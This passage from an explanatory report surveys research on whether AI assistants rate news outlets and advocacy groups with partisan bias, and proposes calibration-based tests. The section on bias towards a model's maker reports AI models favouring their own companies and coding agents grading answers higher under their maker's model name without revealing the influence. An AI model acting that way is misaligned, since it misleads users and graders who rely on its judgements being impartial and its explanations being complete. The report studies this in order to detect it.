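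One error in the study involved organisations much more like advocacy groups. Five of the nine models mistook the American Lyme Disease Foundation's website for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's, because their web addresses are nearly identical. This mistake could give a patients' charity the reputation of a group that goes to court for animals, though it isn't partisan bias.

### Reliable outlets on the right

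Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, gave models more information. They showed six models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, the homepage text of 2,286 English-language outlets and asked whether each outlet was reliable. NewsGuard had rated 1,188 of the outlets reliable and 1,098 unreliable.

The models correctly labelled between 85% and 97% of the unreliable outlets, but some did much worse on reliable ones. GPT-4o mini labelled 32% of the reliable outlets unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. The researchers then repeatedly sampled 40 outlets from each combination of political leaning and reliability. Among outlets that NewsGuard considered reliable, the models mislabelled right-leaning ones more often than centrist or left-leaning ones.

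Loru and colleagues say this doesn't indicate that the models hold partisan preferences. They think extremist rhetoric and misinformation often appear together in training text, so models give lower credibility ratings to legitimate conservative journalism that uses some of the same words. That is a plausible cause, but the result is still partisan bias if the outlets deserved better ratings.

The outlets may not have deserved better. NewsGuard's "reliable" group includes outlets that pass easily and outlets that barely pass. If more of the right-leaning ones barely passed, an even-handed model would also make more mistakes about them. Comparing outlets with nearly equal NewsGuard scores would help rule this out.

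Terms such as "trump", "biden" and "deep state" were common among the keywords that the models gave to explain their ratings of unreliable outlets, while GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 often gave "local news" for reliable ones. Keywords that only summarised an outlet's content differed much less between the two groups, which suggests that tone and framing mattered more than topic. If so, advocacy groups could get low ratings, since a campaign against a president's policy almost has to name the president.

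However, a model's rating may not come from the keywords it lists. In the same study, models did nearly as well without the homepage. On a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, Gemini scored 0.86 with the homepage and 0.78 with only the web address, while GPT-4o mini scored 0.79 and 0.77. Much of the judgement seems to come from what the model already associates with the name.

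Loru and colleagues also had 50 people in Rome assess Italian outlets, using the same procedure as a set of AI agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The people's ratings had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's, and the agents rejected 77% of the outlets that people considered reliable. The agents put more weight on openness about ownership, and the people on language and writing. The comparison covered only 27 outlets, too few to show whether the judgements favoured a party. But it does show that an assistant can seem harsh to ordinary readers because it uses a stricter standard, without any political bias.

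### Praise for outlets of equal reliability

Peterson (2024), in *What does AI consider praiseworthy?*, also tried to separate political leaning from reliability. He told six models about plans to support or oppose various news sources, such as promoting one on social media, and recorded whether each model praised the plan, criticised it or stayed neutral. Before any adjustment, the models were less favourable to right-leaning sources. Once Peterson accounted for Ad Fontes Media's reliability scores, leaning made almost no difference for Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3 and Qwen 1.5 still favoured left-leaning sources.

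Peterson considers the remaining effects small, but a conservative publisher may disagree. The largest effect was Qwen's, where each point to the right on a scale from −28 to 44 lowered the log odds of a more favourable reply by 0.013. At equal reliability, moving from 20 points left of centre to 20 points right would therefore lower the odds of a more favourable reply by about 40% for Qwen and about 4% for Claude.

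The Ad Fontes data also contained errors, such as placing Newsmax and The Daily Signal, both conservative, left of centre. Errors like these tend to make the effect of an outlet's political leaning look weaker than it is, so Peterson repeated the analysis with AllSides' labels. Llama and Qwen still favoured the left, and leaning now affected Llama's judgements more than reliability did, but Gemini's lean was no longer significant.

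This is good evidence that reliability explains much of the raw skew in some models, and that a partisan lean remains in others. It is weaker evidence about verdicts on credibility, because a model can encourage someone's plan without judging the outlet credible. Claude also stayed neutral about 65% of the time, which left less behaviour to measure.

### When only the name changes

Researchers can isolate the effect of an outlet's name by putting different names on the same story. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, showed twelve models pairs of stories with the same meaning but different outlets' names, and asked which story had higher journalistic standards. The larger models strongly preferred some names, and their rankings were similar across companies, as Yang and Menczer had found.

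Khan and colleagues then gave models three real articles on each of 3,855 events, one from the left, one from the centre and one from the right. The models chose among the three with the outlets' names shown, hidden or swapped. Most of the larger models preferred left-leaning and centrist outlets, and swapping the names noticeably changed which articles they chose. A right-leaning article was chosen more often under a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name. Telling the models not to favour any source barely reduced the preference for the left and centre, and sometimes increased it.

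Preferring certain news outlets can be reasonable. If nobody has checked a story, the fact that Reuters published it is a reason to believe it. Two stories that make the same claims are equally accurate whatever outlet's name is attached, but the name might still indicate something about journalistic standards, which the models had to judge. Khan and colleagues take no position on whether the preferences are desirable, and their test can't measure how much of the lean is unjustified.

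Small models had weaker preferences than large ones, perhaps because they had learned less about outlets' reputations. A political lean may therefore persist as models become more capable.

In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) measured how much an outlet's name can change a model's answer. They made screenshots of six non-political articles under the mastheads of eight British and American outlets, then asked whether each was a credible news source. Changing only the masthead raised the chance that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images, would answer "yes" from about 1% for the *National Enquirer* to 99.8% for *The New York Times*. The model's ranking of the outlets had a correlation of 0.88 with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, but with only eight outlets, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.26 to 1.

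This swing isn't alarming in itself, because the answer to a question about a source should depend on the source. Liao and Cao found a more worrying result when they also varied the articles, comparing well-sourced versions with versions full of warning signs. The outlet's name had about 1.8 times as much influence as the content. They didn't test whether the model favoured a party, but one of its clearest mistakes favoured a conservative newspaper. It rated the *Daily Mail* above the left-leaning *Daily Mirror*, while Media Bias/Fact Check rates the *Mirror* higher. A single pair proves little, but errors based on reputation can help either side.

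In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) used invented sources to exclude the effect of real reputations. They took fictional people, places and organisations from an existing dataset, altered details about them to make 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts, and attributed the facts to these sources. The 13 models they tested generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media accounts.

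The invented sources had no party affiliation, but this ranking could still have partisan effects. The party in government can speak through official agencies, while a protest movement may have only its members' posts. Schuster and colleagues didn't include advocacy groups, so it's unclear where a group such as Parents for Safe Streets would rank. Residents who dispute a council's crash figures would probably start at a disadvantage, even if their own count was correct.

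Repeating a claim from a less trusted source could make models favour it over a claim from a more trusted one. This helps a campaign that gets its press release reprinted on many websites. Schuster and colleagues developed a training method that reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the models' original preference for more trusted sources.

Both teams also found that a model's stated preferences can differ from those it acts on. In 38 of the 195 comparisons by Schuster and colleagues, a model named one kind of source as more credible but tended to adopt the other's facts when the two conflicted. A company could therefore remove a lean from its assistant's explicit ratings without removing it from the assistant's choice of sources.

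### Which outlets assistants cite

Studies of citations measure those choices more directly. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. The models that could search the web cited PolitiFact most often, followed by outlets such as the Associated Press and CNN. NewsGuard rated nearly 99% of the cited sources as generally credible, but the mix leaned left, even when PolitiFact was excluded. The researchers left open whether the models, their search systems or the supply of information caused the lean.

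*How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025) found a similar pattern when models were asked to attribute fact-checks to outlets from a list of ten. Most citations went to The Washington Post, The New York Times and CNN, and very few went to the Washington Examiner, the New York Post and Fox News. The lean was clear in ChatGPT and Claude. But 62.5% of Claude's results and 99.4% of Gemini's fell outside the list, so the comparison leaves out most of what those two models cited.

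*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* used Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings and found that sources in all six AI search engines leaned left on average, as did those in Google and Bing. The language models therefore can't be the only cause. Left-leaning outlets may publish more on the topics people search for, for instance, or put less of their work behind paywalls. Google and Bing could also be biased, so matching them doesn't make an AI search engine neutral.

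The Media Research Center, a conservative watchdog, goes much further. Its president, David Bozell, told Fox News that AI products "can no longer be considered neutral and cannot be trusted". The center's examples include ChatGPT's statement in January that nobody named Charlie Kirk had been assassinated, months after the conservative activist's murder. Fox News also asked chatbots about the latest developments involving Graham Platner, a Democratic Senate candidate in Maine. Gemini and Claude left out the network's recent report on offensive posts that Platner had deleted. ChatGPT mentioned his old posts but not their contents.

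Examples like these can reveal serious mistakes, but they can't establish a partisan pattern. ChatGPT may have made its error about Kirk because its training data ended before his death and it didn't search the web. The question about Platner wasn't matched with one about a Republican with a similar scandal, as it would be in a paired-prompt test. Fox News was also judging whether assistants had used its own reporting. Still, the omission of a candidate's offensive posts is worth investigating, which anyone could do by asking the same question about several dozen candidates from each party. Google told Fox News that Gemini is designed to give neutral responses that favour no ideology or candidate.

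### Why a skew isn't proof of bias

A perfectly fair rater would give the two sides different average ratings if their sources really differed. Suppose a country has 100 left-leaning outlets, of which 80 are reliable, and 100 right-leaning outlets, of which 60 are. Three raters assess them all:

| | Left-leaning outlets rated reliable | Right-leaning outlets rated reliable | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|
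| Rater who makes no mistakes | 80 | 60 | 20 points |
| Rater who wrongly fails 5% of reliable left-leaning outlets and 20% of reliable right-leaning ones | 76 | 48 | 28 points |
| Rater who passes equal numbers | 70 | 70 | None |

The first rater has a large skew but no bias. In the second rater's results, 20 points of the skew reflect a real difference between the outlets and the other eight are bias. The third rater has no skew, but must have failed at least 10 reliable left-leaning outlets and passed at least 10 unreliable right-leaning ones. A company that trained its assistant to give both sides the same average would be training it to make the third rater's mistakes.

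There is good evidence that what Americans share online differs by party. *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh, Yang and colleagues, 2024) studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 presidential election. Twitter later suspended Trump supporters much more often than Biden supporters, but the Trump supporters had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites. This difference in sharing held when politically balanced groups of laypeople rated the sites, and even when only Republicans did. A policy that ignored party could therefore have produced unequal suspensions.

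In *Partisan asymmetries in exposure to misinformation*, Rao, Morstatter and Lerman (2022) found that conservatives were also more likely to see and share misinformation about Covid-19 on Twitter. But they classified users by the sources those users shared, so anyone who thinks source ratings are unfair to conservatives can object to this result on the same grounds.

In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) used Community Notes instead of source ratings. X shows a note only when people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. They examined 218,382 notes that users proposed on English-language posts between January 2023 and June 2024. Republicans' posts attracted 1.5 times as many proposed notes as Democrats' posts, and 10.4% of those notes were rated helpful, compared with 6.8% for Democrats. Republicans'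 posts therefore received 2.3 times as many helpful notes.

Renault and colleagues checked whether Republicans simply posted more. In a random sample of 474,394 posts, Democrats posted more than Republicans, even after Elon Musk bought the company. This makes volume an unlikely explanation, but the comparison doesn't account for views. If Republicans wrote more of the posts that millions of people see, they would attract more notes even if both parties made errors at the same rate.

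The difference in success rates is harder to dismiss, but it depends on the notes as well as the posts. A misleading post won't get a helpful note if the people who object to it write bad ones. If Republicans wrote most of the notes on Democrats' posts and wrote them less well, differences in note-writing skill would explain part of the gap. The study therefore makes it unlikely that bias among fact-checkers explains the whole difference between the parties, but its figure of 2.3 doesn't measure the ratio of false posts.

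Even a real difference between averages is a poor reason to mark down a particular group. In the invented country, someone who knows only an outlet's leaning should think it 80% likely to be reliable if it leans left and 60% if it leans right. If she then learns that the outlet corrects its errors promptly, and that reliable outlets are nine times as likely to do this as unreliable ones, the probabilities rise to 97% and 93%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to four. With a few more facts of this kind, the outlet's leaning would hardly affect her estimate.

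An assistant should therefore look for facts about the group itself. This matters more for advocacy groups, because the studies of sharing concern individual users. Nobody should infer how accurate a taxpayers' group is from the posts of people who share its politics.

### Whether the standard leans too

Conservatives can reply that the expert ratings are themselves unfair, since American journalists and academics tend to be liberal. If so, comparing models with experts will underestimate the models' bias, and a model that copied the experts exactly would appear unbiased. Suppose a right-leaning outlet deserves a rating of 0.6, experts give it 0.5 and a model gives it 0.45. The model's error is 0.05 when measured against the experts' rating, but its real error is 0.15.

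The best answer to this objection comes from balanced groups of laypeople. Yang and Menczer also cite an experiment by Pennycook and Rand in which people's ratings of news sources varied with their politics, but the combined ratings from both sides correlated strongly with experts'. Republicans and Democrats together would be unlikely to reproduce a standard that existed only because experts were liberal.

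This doesn't prove that the expert ratings are fair to every outlet. Laypeople may trust famous names and distrust unfamiliar ones, much as models seem to, so both could underrate a careful but obscure conservative website. A panel of laypeople would also be little help in judging a local advocacy group that none of them had heard of.

Using checked claims instead of ratings helps only if the checkers choose claims fairly. Suppose 10% of each party's statements are false, and a fact-checker examines 100 random statements by Democrats but the 100 most suspicious by Republicans. The Republicans will look far less honest even if every check is correct. PolitiFact's archive and similar collections aren't random samples of what politicians say, so the share of a party's statements judged false in them is a doubtful measure of its honesty.

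### Separating bias from a real difference

A convincing test would start with a random sample of statements from advocacy groups on both sides. Researchers would remove the groups' names, and a pair of checkers with opposing politics would compare each statement with primary records. This would give every group a track record that didn't depend on its reputation. The checkers would disagree about some statements, and the researchers should publish how many, because leaving out disputed statements could favour whichever side makes vaguer claims.

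The researchers would then ask assistants about the groups and compare the error rates for left-leaning and right-leaning groups. For each side, they would measure how often an assistant judges a group with a good record not credible and how often it judges a group with a bad record credible. If assistants treat groups with equal records alike, the skew comes from a real difference in the groups' records. Otherwise, at least part of the skew is bias.

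The study would need about 200 reliable groups on each side to distinguish an error rate of 10% from one of 20% with confidence, and each group would need enough checkable statements for a meaningful record. The sample would probably include many national organisations and few local ones.

Testing models on invented groups would be much easier than testing them on real ones. Researchers could describe a cyclists' group and a drivers' group with the same number of false statements, the same record of corrections and the same kind of undisclosed funder. Because the groups would differ only in their cause, a consistent gap between their ratings would be bias, and nobody would have to agree on an expert standard first. But the test would miss any bias that comes from real groups' reputations, because a model has learned nothing about invented ones.

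Swapping real names could detect that bias. Researchers could attribute the same report on taxes first to the Heritage Foundation and then to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. If an assistant trusted the report much more under one name, they could check whether the organisations' fact-checking records justified the gap. For example, if 3% of one organisation's statements were false and 5% of the other's, that might justify slightly more trust in the first, but not calling the report reliable 90% of the time under its name and only 40% under the other's.

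## How calibration could be measured

A percentage rating can be too high or too low only if it predicts something people can check. "Parents for Safe Streets is 70% credible" predicts nothing, because the number depends partly on how the rater weights accuracy, openness and selection, and no later event could show it to be wrong. Researchers can score a forecast of how often a group's claims will prove accurate. Existing studies score models' confidence on trivia, science questions and individual claims, and AI companies test models on political arguments, but this evidence doesn't cover verdicts on advocacy groups or news outlets.

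### Ratings that can be wrong

Suppose an assistant says that a factual claim drawn at random from this year's Parents for Safe Streets leaflets has a 70% chance of proving accurate when checked. That forecast specifies the documents, the period and the event. Checking one claim reveals little about the forecast's accuracy, since a 70% forecast is compatible with either result. But suppose the assistant gives 70% to 1,000 claims by many groups. If it is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often the events happen, about 700 of those claims should prove accurate.

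Testers could turn openness and selection into forecasts too. The assistant might give a probability that the group will name its largest funder within 30 days if a reader asks, or that the years missing from a randomly chosen leaflet would weaken its case. Testers would score each forecast separately, so they wouldn't have to merge the three qualities into one number.

The Brier score is a common way to score such forecasts. For each claim, p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the claim survives and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the average of (p − y)², so lower is better. A forecaster who believes a claim has a 70% chance of surviving expects to score 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 if she says 70%, 0.25 if she says 90%, and 0.30 if she says 100%. Statisticians call this a proper scoring rule because she gets the best expected score by stating the probability she believes. If the score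 used the absolute difference |p − y| instead of the square, she would expect 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, pair the Brier score with a signed measure, the average of p − y. For claims by advocacy groups, a positive signed error means that the assistant trusts the claims too much, and a negative one means that it trusts them too little.

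### Three models and two sides

Suppose the claims of groups on side A are accurate 80% of the time and those of groups on side B 60% of the time, and a test uses equal numbers from each. Three models give every claim from a side the same probability:

| | Side A | Side B | Brier score | Signed error, side A | Signed error, side B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 80% | 60% | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
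| Model 2 | 70% | 70% | 0.21 | −10 points | +10 points |
| Model 3 | 90% | 50% | 0.21 | +10 points | −10 points |

Model 2 removes the gap between the sides and Model 3 doubles it, yet they have the same Brier score. Splitting the score by side doesn't distinguish them either, because both score 0.17 on side A and 0.25 on side B. Only the signed errors show that Model 2 rates side A too low and Model 3 rates side B too low.

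The errors also cancel out across the whole test, so all three models have an overall signed error of zero. Model 2 passes the ordinary test of calibration, since it gives every claim a 70% chance of being accurate and 70% of all the claims are accurate. A company could truthfully publish that result while its assistant overrated one side and underrated the other.

Model 3's mistake is easier to repair than Model 2's. The company could replace every 90% with 80% and every 50% with 60%, which would turn Model 3 into Model 1. Relabelling can't repair Model 2, which gives every claim the same number and so provides no information about which claims deserve more trust.

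### Equal ratings and calibrated ratings

A company that insists on equal average ratings will get at least one side wrong if the sides differ in accuracy. If 80% of side A's claims are true and 60% of side B's are, calibrated ratings have to average 80% for A and 60% for B, so no shared average, such as 70%, can be right for both.

Model 1 is still unfair, because it rates every group by its side. Suppose each side has published 200 claims, and that careful groups are accurate 90% of the time and careless ones 50%. Careful groups made 150 of side A's claims and 50 of side B's, which produces the overall figures of 80% and 60%. Model 1 gives a careful group on side B only 60%. A fourth model, based on each group's record rather than its politics, would give careful groups 90% and careless groups 50% on both sides. Its signed error is zero for each side, and its Brier score is 0.17, better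 than Model 1's.

Side B could still complain about the fourth model. If the assistant adds a warning to every claim it rates at 50%, it will warn readers about 75 of side B's 120 accurate claims (63%) and 25 of side A's 160 (16%). But half of the claims with warnings are false on both sides, so a warning means the same thing for each. The company could equalise these rates by treating equally careless groups differently, but that would be partisan bias. A better remedy is to check the individual claims and remove the warnings from accurate ones, whoever made them.

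### A test for advocacy groups

The earlier test for separating partisan bias from a real difference could be extended to assistants' forecasts about advocacy groups. It would have six steps:

1. Researchers list groups from charity and lobbying registers and sort them by issue and income. They draw equal numbers from each side within each category, so that a large gun-rights group has a large gun-control group as its counterpart.
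2. They collect what these groups published in a fixed period and draw factual claims at random, before seeing any of the assistant's ratings.
3. They keep only claims that first appeared after the model's training data ended.
4. They ask the assistant how likely a random claim by each group is to survive checking. Then they ask about each sampled claim, once with the group's name and once without it.
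5. An editor removes names and slogans, and two checkers with opposing politics compare each claim with primary records, as before. The checkers don't see the assistant's forecast.
6. The researchers publish the Brier score, the signed error for each side, and a separate count of the claims on which the checkers disagreed.

Matching groups by issue and size keeps an assistant's other preferences from being mistaken for political bias. For example, an assistant that distrusts small groups would seem to favour side A if most of the small groups were on side B. But a matched sample doesn't show how accurate each side's groups are overall. Some groups have no obvious side, such as Parents for Safe Streets, which might include voters of every party. The researchers should leave such groups out of the comparison between sides or report them separately.

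Testing on new claims matters because an assistant may have already seen the verdicts on old ones. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the study behind Stanford's test on PolitiFact claims, shows how much access to the answer can change a result. Without search or other help, ordinary models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3 on a measure of accuracy across PolitiFact's six grades, where 1 is perfect. GPT-4o reached 0.90 when the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's articles. But each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, so the model often only had to find the right summary and copy the grade. Finding existing verdicts is useful in a product, but it doesn't show that a model can assess a claim nobody has checked.

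An assistant with web search can find answers that appeared after its training, so the researchers also have to record its forecasts before anyone publishes a fact-check. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact did something similar when it asked chatbots about false claims shortly before publishing its articles on them. It found 39 major errors in the first five months. Some chatbots corrected themselves days later, often citing Full Fact's articles, so a tester who had waited would have recorded fewer mistakes.

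Hiding the source will often fail because the claim itself, such as that a bypass cut crashes, suggests who made it. This is why the checkers should have opposing politics. The researchers should list the claims the checkers disagree on in a separate column, because leaving them out can change the result. If 60 of a group's 100 claims are accurate, 25 are inaccurate and 15 are in dispute, its accuracy could be from 60% to 75%. This range is wider than the errors of Models 2 and 3, so the researchers should recalculate each side's signed error at both ends of the range.

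Checkers' mistakes also distort the result. If they mark 5% of accurate claims false and 5% of false claims accurate, side A's 80% will appear as 77%, and Model 1 will look overconfident by three points. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports that automatic marking had rejected answers such as "Hazell" because the answer key said "James Hazell". Correcting such mistakes raised measured accuracy by four points for one model and three for another, and made both look noticeably better calibrated.

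### How many claims a 10-point difference needs

Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the two sides' signed errors, at the usual 5% significance level. With accuracy near 80% and 60%, the number of claims needed on each side is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 314.

This assumes that the claims are independent, as if each came from a different group. Researchers learn less from ten claims by one group than from ten claims by ten groups, because a careless group tends to be careless repeatedly. With the mixture of careful and careless groups above, and ten claims from each group, testing a model that rates by side would take about 74 groups and 740 claims on each side. If the checkers can't agree on a tenth of the claims, the researchers should start with about 820 a side, or 1,640 in all. Detecting a five-point difference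 would take four times as many claims.

At two hours per check and two checkers per claim, 1,640 claims would take about 6,600 hours, or between three and four years of full-time work for one person. An AI company could easily pay for that much work, but few volunteers could. A much smaller test would be too imprecise. With 50 claims on each side, the margin of error on the difference would be about 18 percentage points.

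A test like this can include local groups even though each publishes too little to have a track record. Because the test measures the assistant, researchers could use a dozen claims from each of many small groups to learn whether it misjudges such groups in general, but not whether it is right about a particular group, such as Parents for Safe Streets.

### The companies' even-handedness tests

AI companies mostly publish a different kind of political test. In a paired-prompt test, the tester makes the same request twice with only the political side swapped, then compares the answers. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested six models on 1,350 such pairs covering 150 American political topics. The requests ranged from persuasive essays to funny stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers in each pair were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence.

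Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic considers the first four about equal. Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their companies' standing instructions, which Anthropic says can noticeably affect the result, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. In Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026), two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 95% and 96%.

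The November test also measured how often models acknowledged the other side's arguments and how often they refused. Opus 4.1 mentioned opposing views in 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. Opus 4.1 refused 5% of requests, Sonnet 4.5 refused 3%, and Llama 4 refused 9%.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics. The versions run from an angry liberal one through a neutral one to an angry conservative one. A grading model looked for five faults:

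- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying it
- giving political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing without a good reason.

The scale runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. At their worst, the older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than earlier models. Angry liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than angry conservative ones did.

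OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT's real answers, including recipes and computer code, show signs of political bias. If 3.9% of answers were political, the share Zu found among publicly available conversations, then fewer than about 0.26% of political answers, or one in 390, would show signs of bias. That would still be a low rate, but OpenAI left out web search, which is probably the step that matters most when a user asks about an obscure group.

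Neither test measures accuracy. If a tester asked the three invented models to rate groups from both sides, Model 2 would look the most even-handed because it gives every group 70%. A model that gave every group 10% would also pass. Model 1 is the only accurate one, but it might lose marks for its 20-point gap. Equal treatment is a sensible goal when two users each want an essay defending their party's health policy, or when two groups have the same record, but it's the wrong goal when the groups' records differ. Anthropic acknowledges that political bias has no agreed definition and that other measures might give quite different results.

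The grading also has weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed about even-handedness on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise, but the models may agree because they make the same mistakes. Some of their disagreements were also serious. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the graders differed most over Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

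Human readers can also notice a slant that a grading model's instructions don't cover. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in models' answers on contentious topics. A company could ask a similar panel to grade a sample of its pairs, though perceived slant isn't the same as inaccuracy.

### Bias towards a model's maker

When Claude grades Claude and one OpenAI model grades another, the grader might favour its own maker. The same bias could affect verdicts on groups that campaign about AI, some of which criticise the company that built the assistant. To detect this, Forethought proposes "flip tests", in which a tester swaps the organisation, ideology or client in an otherwise identical scenario and checks whether the model favours its maker. For example, the tester could invent a campaign group that accuses an AI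 company of hiding safety problems, then ask Claude to rate the group twice, once with Anthropic as the accused company and once with OpenAI.

Forethought would run similar tests with the user's views swapped, to catch flattery. It would also score stated probabilities with a proper scoring rule and penalise hedging that obscures a model's position. The results would go into league tables that journalists could follow. Companies might then train their models to do well on these particular tests, so Forethought suggests varying the methods from time to time.

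There is already some evidence that AI models are biased towards their makers. In *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), a user mentioned a possible investment in an AI company and asked how likely the "AI bubble" was to pop within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic. GPT models showed no bias towards or against OpenAI, and Gemini was slightly biased against Google. The results were similar when the company was only tagged in a tweet and the user asked about progress by any company. This second version helps because a model could reasonably have read the first question as being about the particular company.

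In another test by Betley and colleagues, coding agents graded answers that were all written by one model but labelled with different models' names. Claude Code gave higher marks to answers labelled Claude Opus 3 than to those labelled GPT-4o, and OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two datasets. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. The agents mostly gave no sign that the names had influenced their marks, so a user couldn't have found the bias by reading their explanations. Many of the biases found across the tests were small. The researchers also developed most of their tests on Claude first, which makes comparisons between companies unfair to Claude.

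Other results suggest that the effect depends heavily on the set-up. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models' preferences between AI companies reversed when the researchers gave them a false identity. In *Structured but Fragile* (2026), models graded cybersecurity plans under swapped names, and the average change in favour of a grader's own name was zero. In the paired-prompt test, Claude's grading put Gemini and Grok slightly ahead of Claude, so a strong bias towards Anthropic is unlikely there. A bias of a point or two is still possible, and the gaps between the top four are about that size.

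### How well models' confidence matches their accuracy

An assistant's forecasts about a group are useful only if its percentages roughly match how often the forecasts come true. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 older models on tasks such as trivia, logic and reading. The models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. They put their chance of guessing a person's age at death to within a year at 34%, when the true chance was about 10%. If the pattern carries over to advocacy groups, assistants will be most overconfident about little-known ones.

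Newer models' Brier scores vary widely. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 of these models 200 private multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Someone who guessed at random and always stated 25% would have scored 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. These scores shouldn't be compared with those from other tests. Model 1, for example, is perfectly calibrated by side but scores 0.20 because its questions leave more uncertainty.

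Checking claims seems to be harder for models than answering trivia questions. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) reports that on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 23.5 points on average. This figure averages the gaps within bands of confidence, so it depends partly on the choice of bands. Combining the model's internal probabilities with the consistency of its reasoning cut the gap to 12.9 points. A company could therefore get a better confidence estimate this way than by asking the model how sure it is.

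*Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to political claims. It tested nine models on 5,000 claims that 174 fact-checking organisations had assessed. Smaller models were more confident than larger ones but less accurate. This could matter for campaign material if companies use small, cheap models for free products or search summaries.

More recent models still disagree about the claims that people want checked. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova (2026) asked five leading models to grade 1,000 claims that users had submitted to Lenz, a fact-checking platform that Jordanov runs. The models disagreed on 63% of the claims, though some of these disagreements may be minor because the scale had five grades from true to false. The models' stated confidence was informative across many claims but a poor guide to any single one, so it is of little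 help to a reader checking one leaflet.

A model can also be highly confident in its own false statements. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* examines claims in biographies that models wrote. Average confidence was 92% for the 83 claims that the evidence supported and 83% for the claims it contradicted, though there were only five of those. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models are more confident in an answer when it is their own than when it comes from the user. A tester should therefore attribute each claim to the group and ask for a probability before the assistant has taken a position on it.

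The newest models can make the opposite mistake. *Frontier models need only one text* (November 2026) tested whether models could identify the author of a text. Claude models understated their confidence, and Claude Fable 5.2 named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in only 0.3% of its answers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was 43% confident on average but right only 5% of the time. Guessing an author is very different from checking a claim about crashes, so a company would have to test its assistant on political claims before telling users what its "70%" means.

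None of these studies breaks down signed error by political side, so a good overall result could hide errors like those of Model 2 or Model 3. *Directional Hallucinations* (Wang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to look for them. Four older models added unsupported sentences to answers about news articles, and an automatic classifier rated about two thirds of those sentences as left-leaning.

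## Memes and campaign messages

Testers can check a forecast about Parents for Safe Streets because the group publishes statements under its own name. A meme often has no known author, so an assistant may have no source to judge. Its main claim is usually implied, and irony can reverse the literal meaning of its words. The picture and caption together can also convey a point that neither conveys alone. Researchers have tested models on memes, tweets and news articles, but in these tests they didn't ask the models for verdicts on advocacy groups or news outlets.

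### One meme, step by step

Suppose someone forwards the parent a photograph of a wrecked school bus with the caption "41 crashes last year. Who needs a second bypass?" The number is correct, since the town had 41 crashes in the fourth year after the bypass opened, but the bus crashed in another country six years ago.

The assistant first has to work out what the meme claims. The question is plainly sarcastic when it appears over a wrecked bus, and most readers will take it to mean that the town needs a second bypass. The same words over a photograph of children cycling down a quiet street would be an argument against one, because 41 crashes is fewer than the 50 before the first bypass. The version with the bus can reasonably be read as claiming that the town had 41 crashes, that they looked something like the one pictured, that 41 is a lot, and that a second bypass would prevent many of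 them. Only the number is in writing, so the meme's maker can deny having meant the rest.

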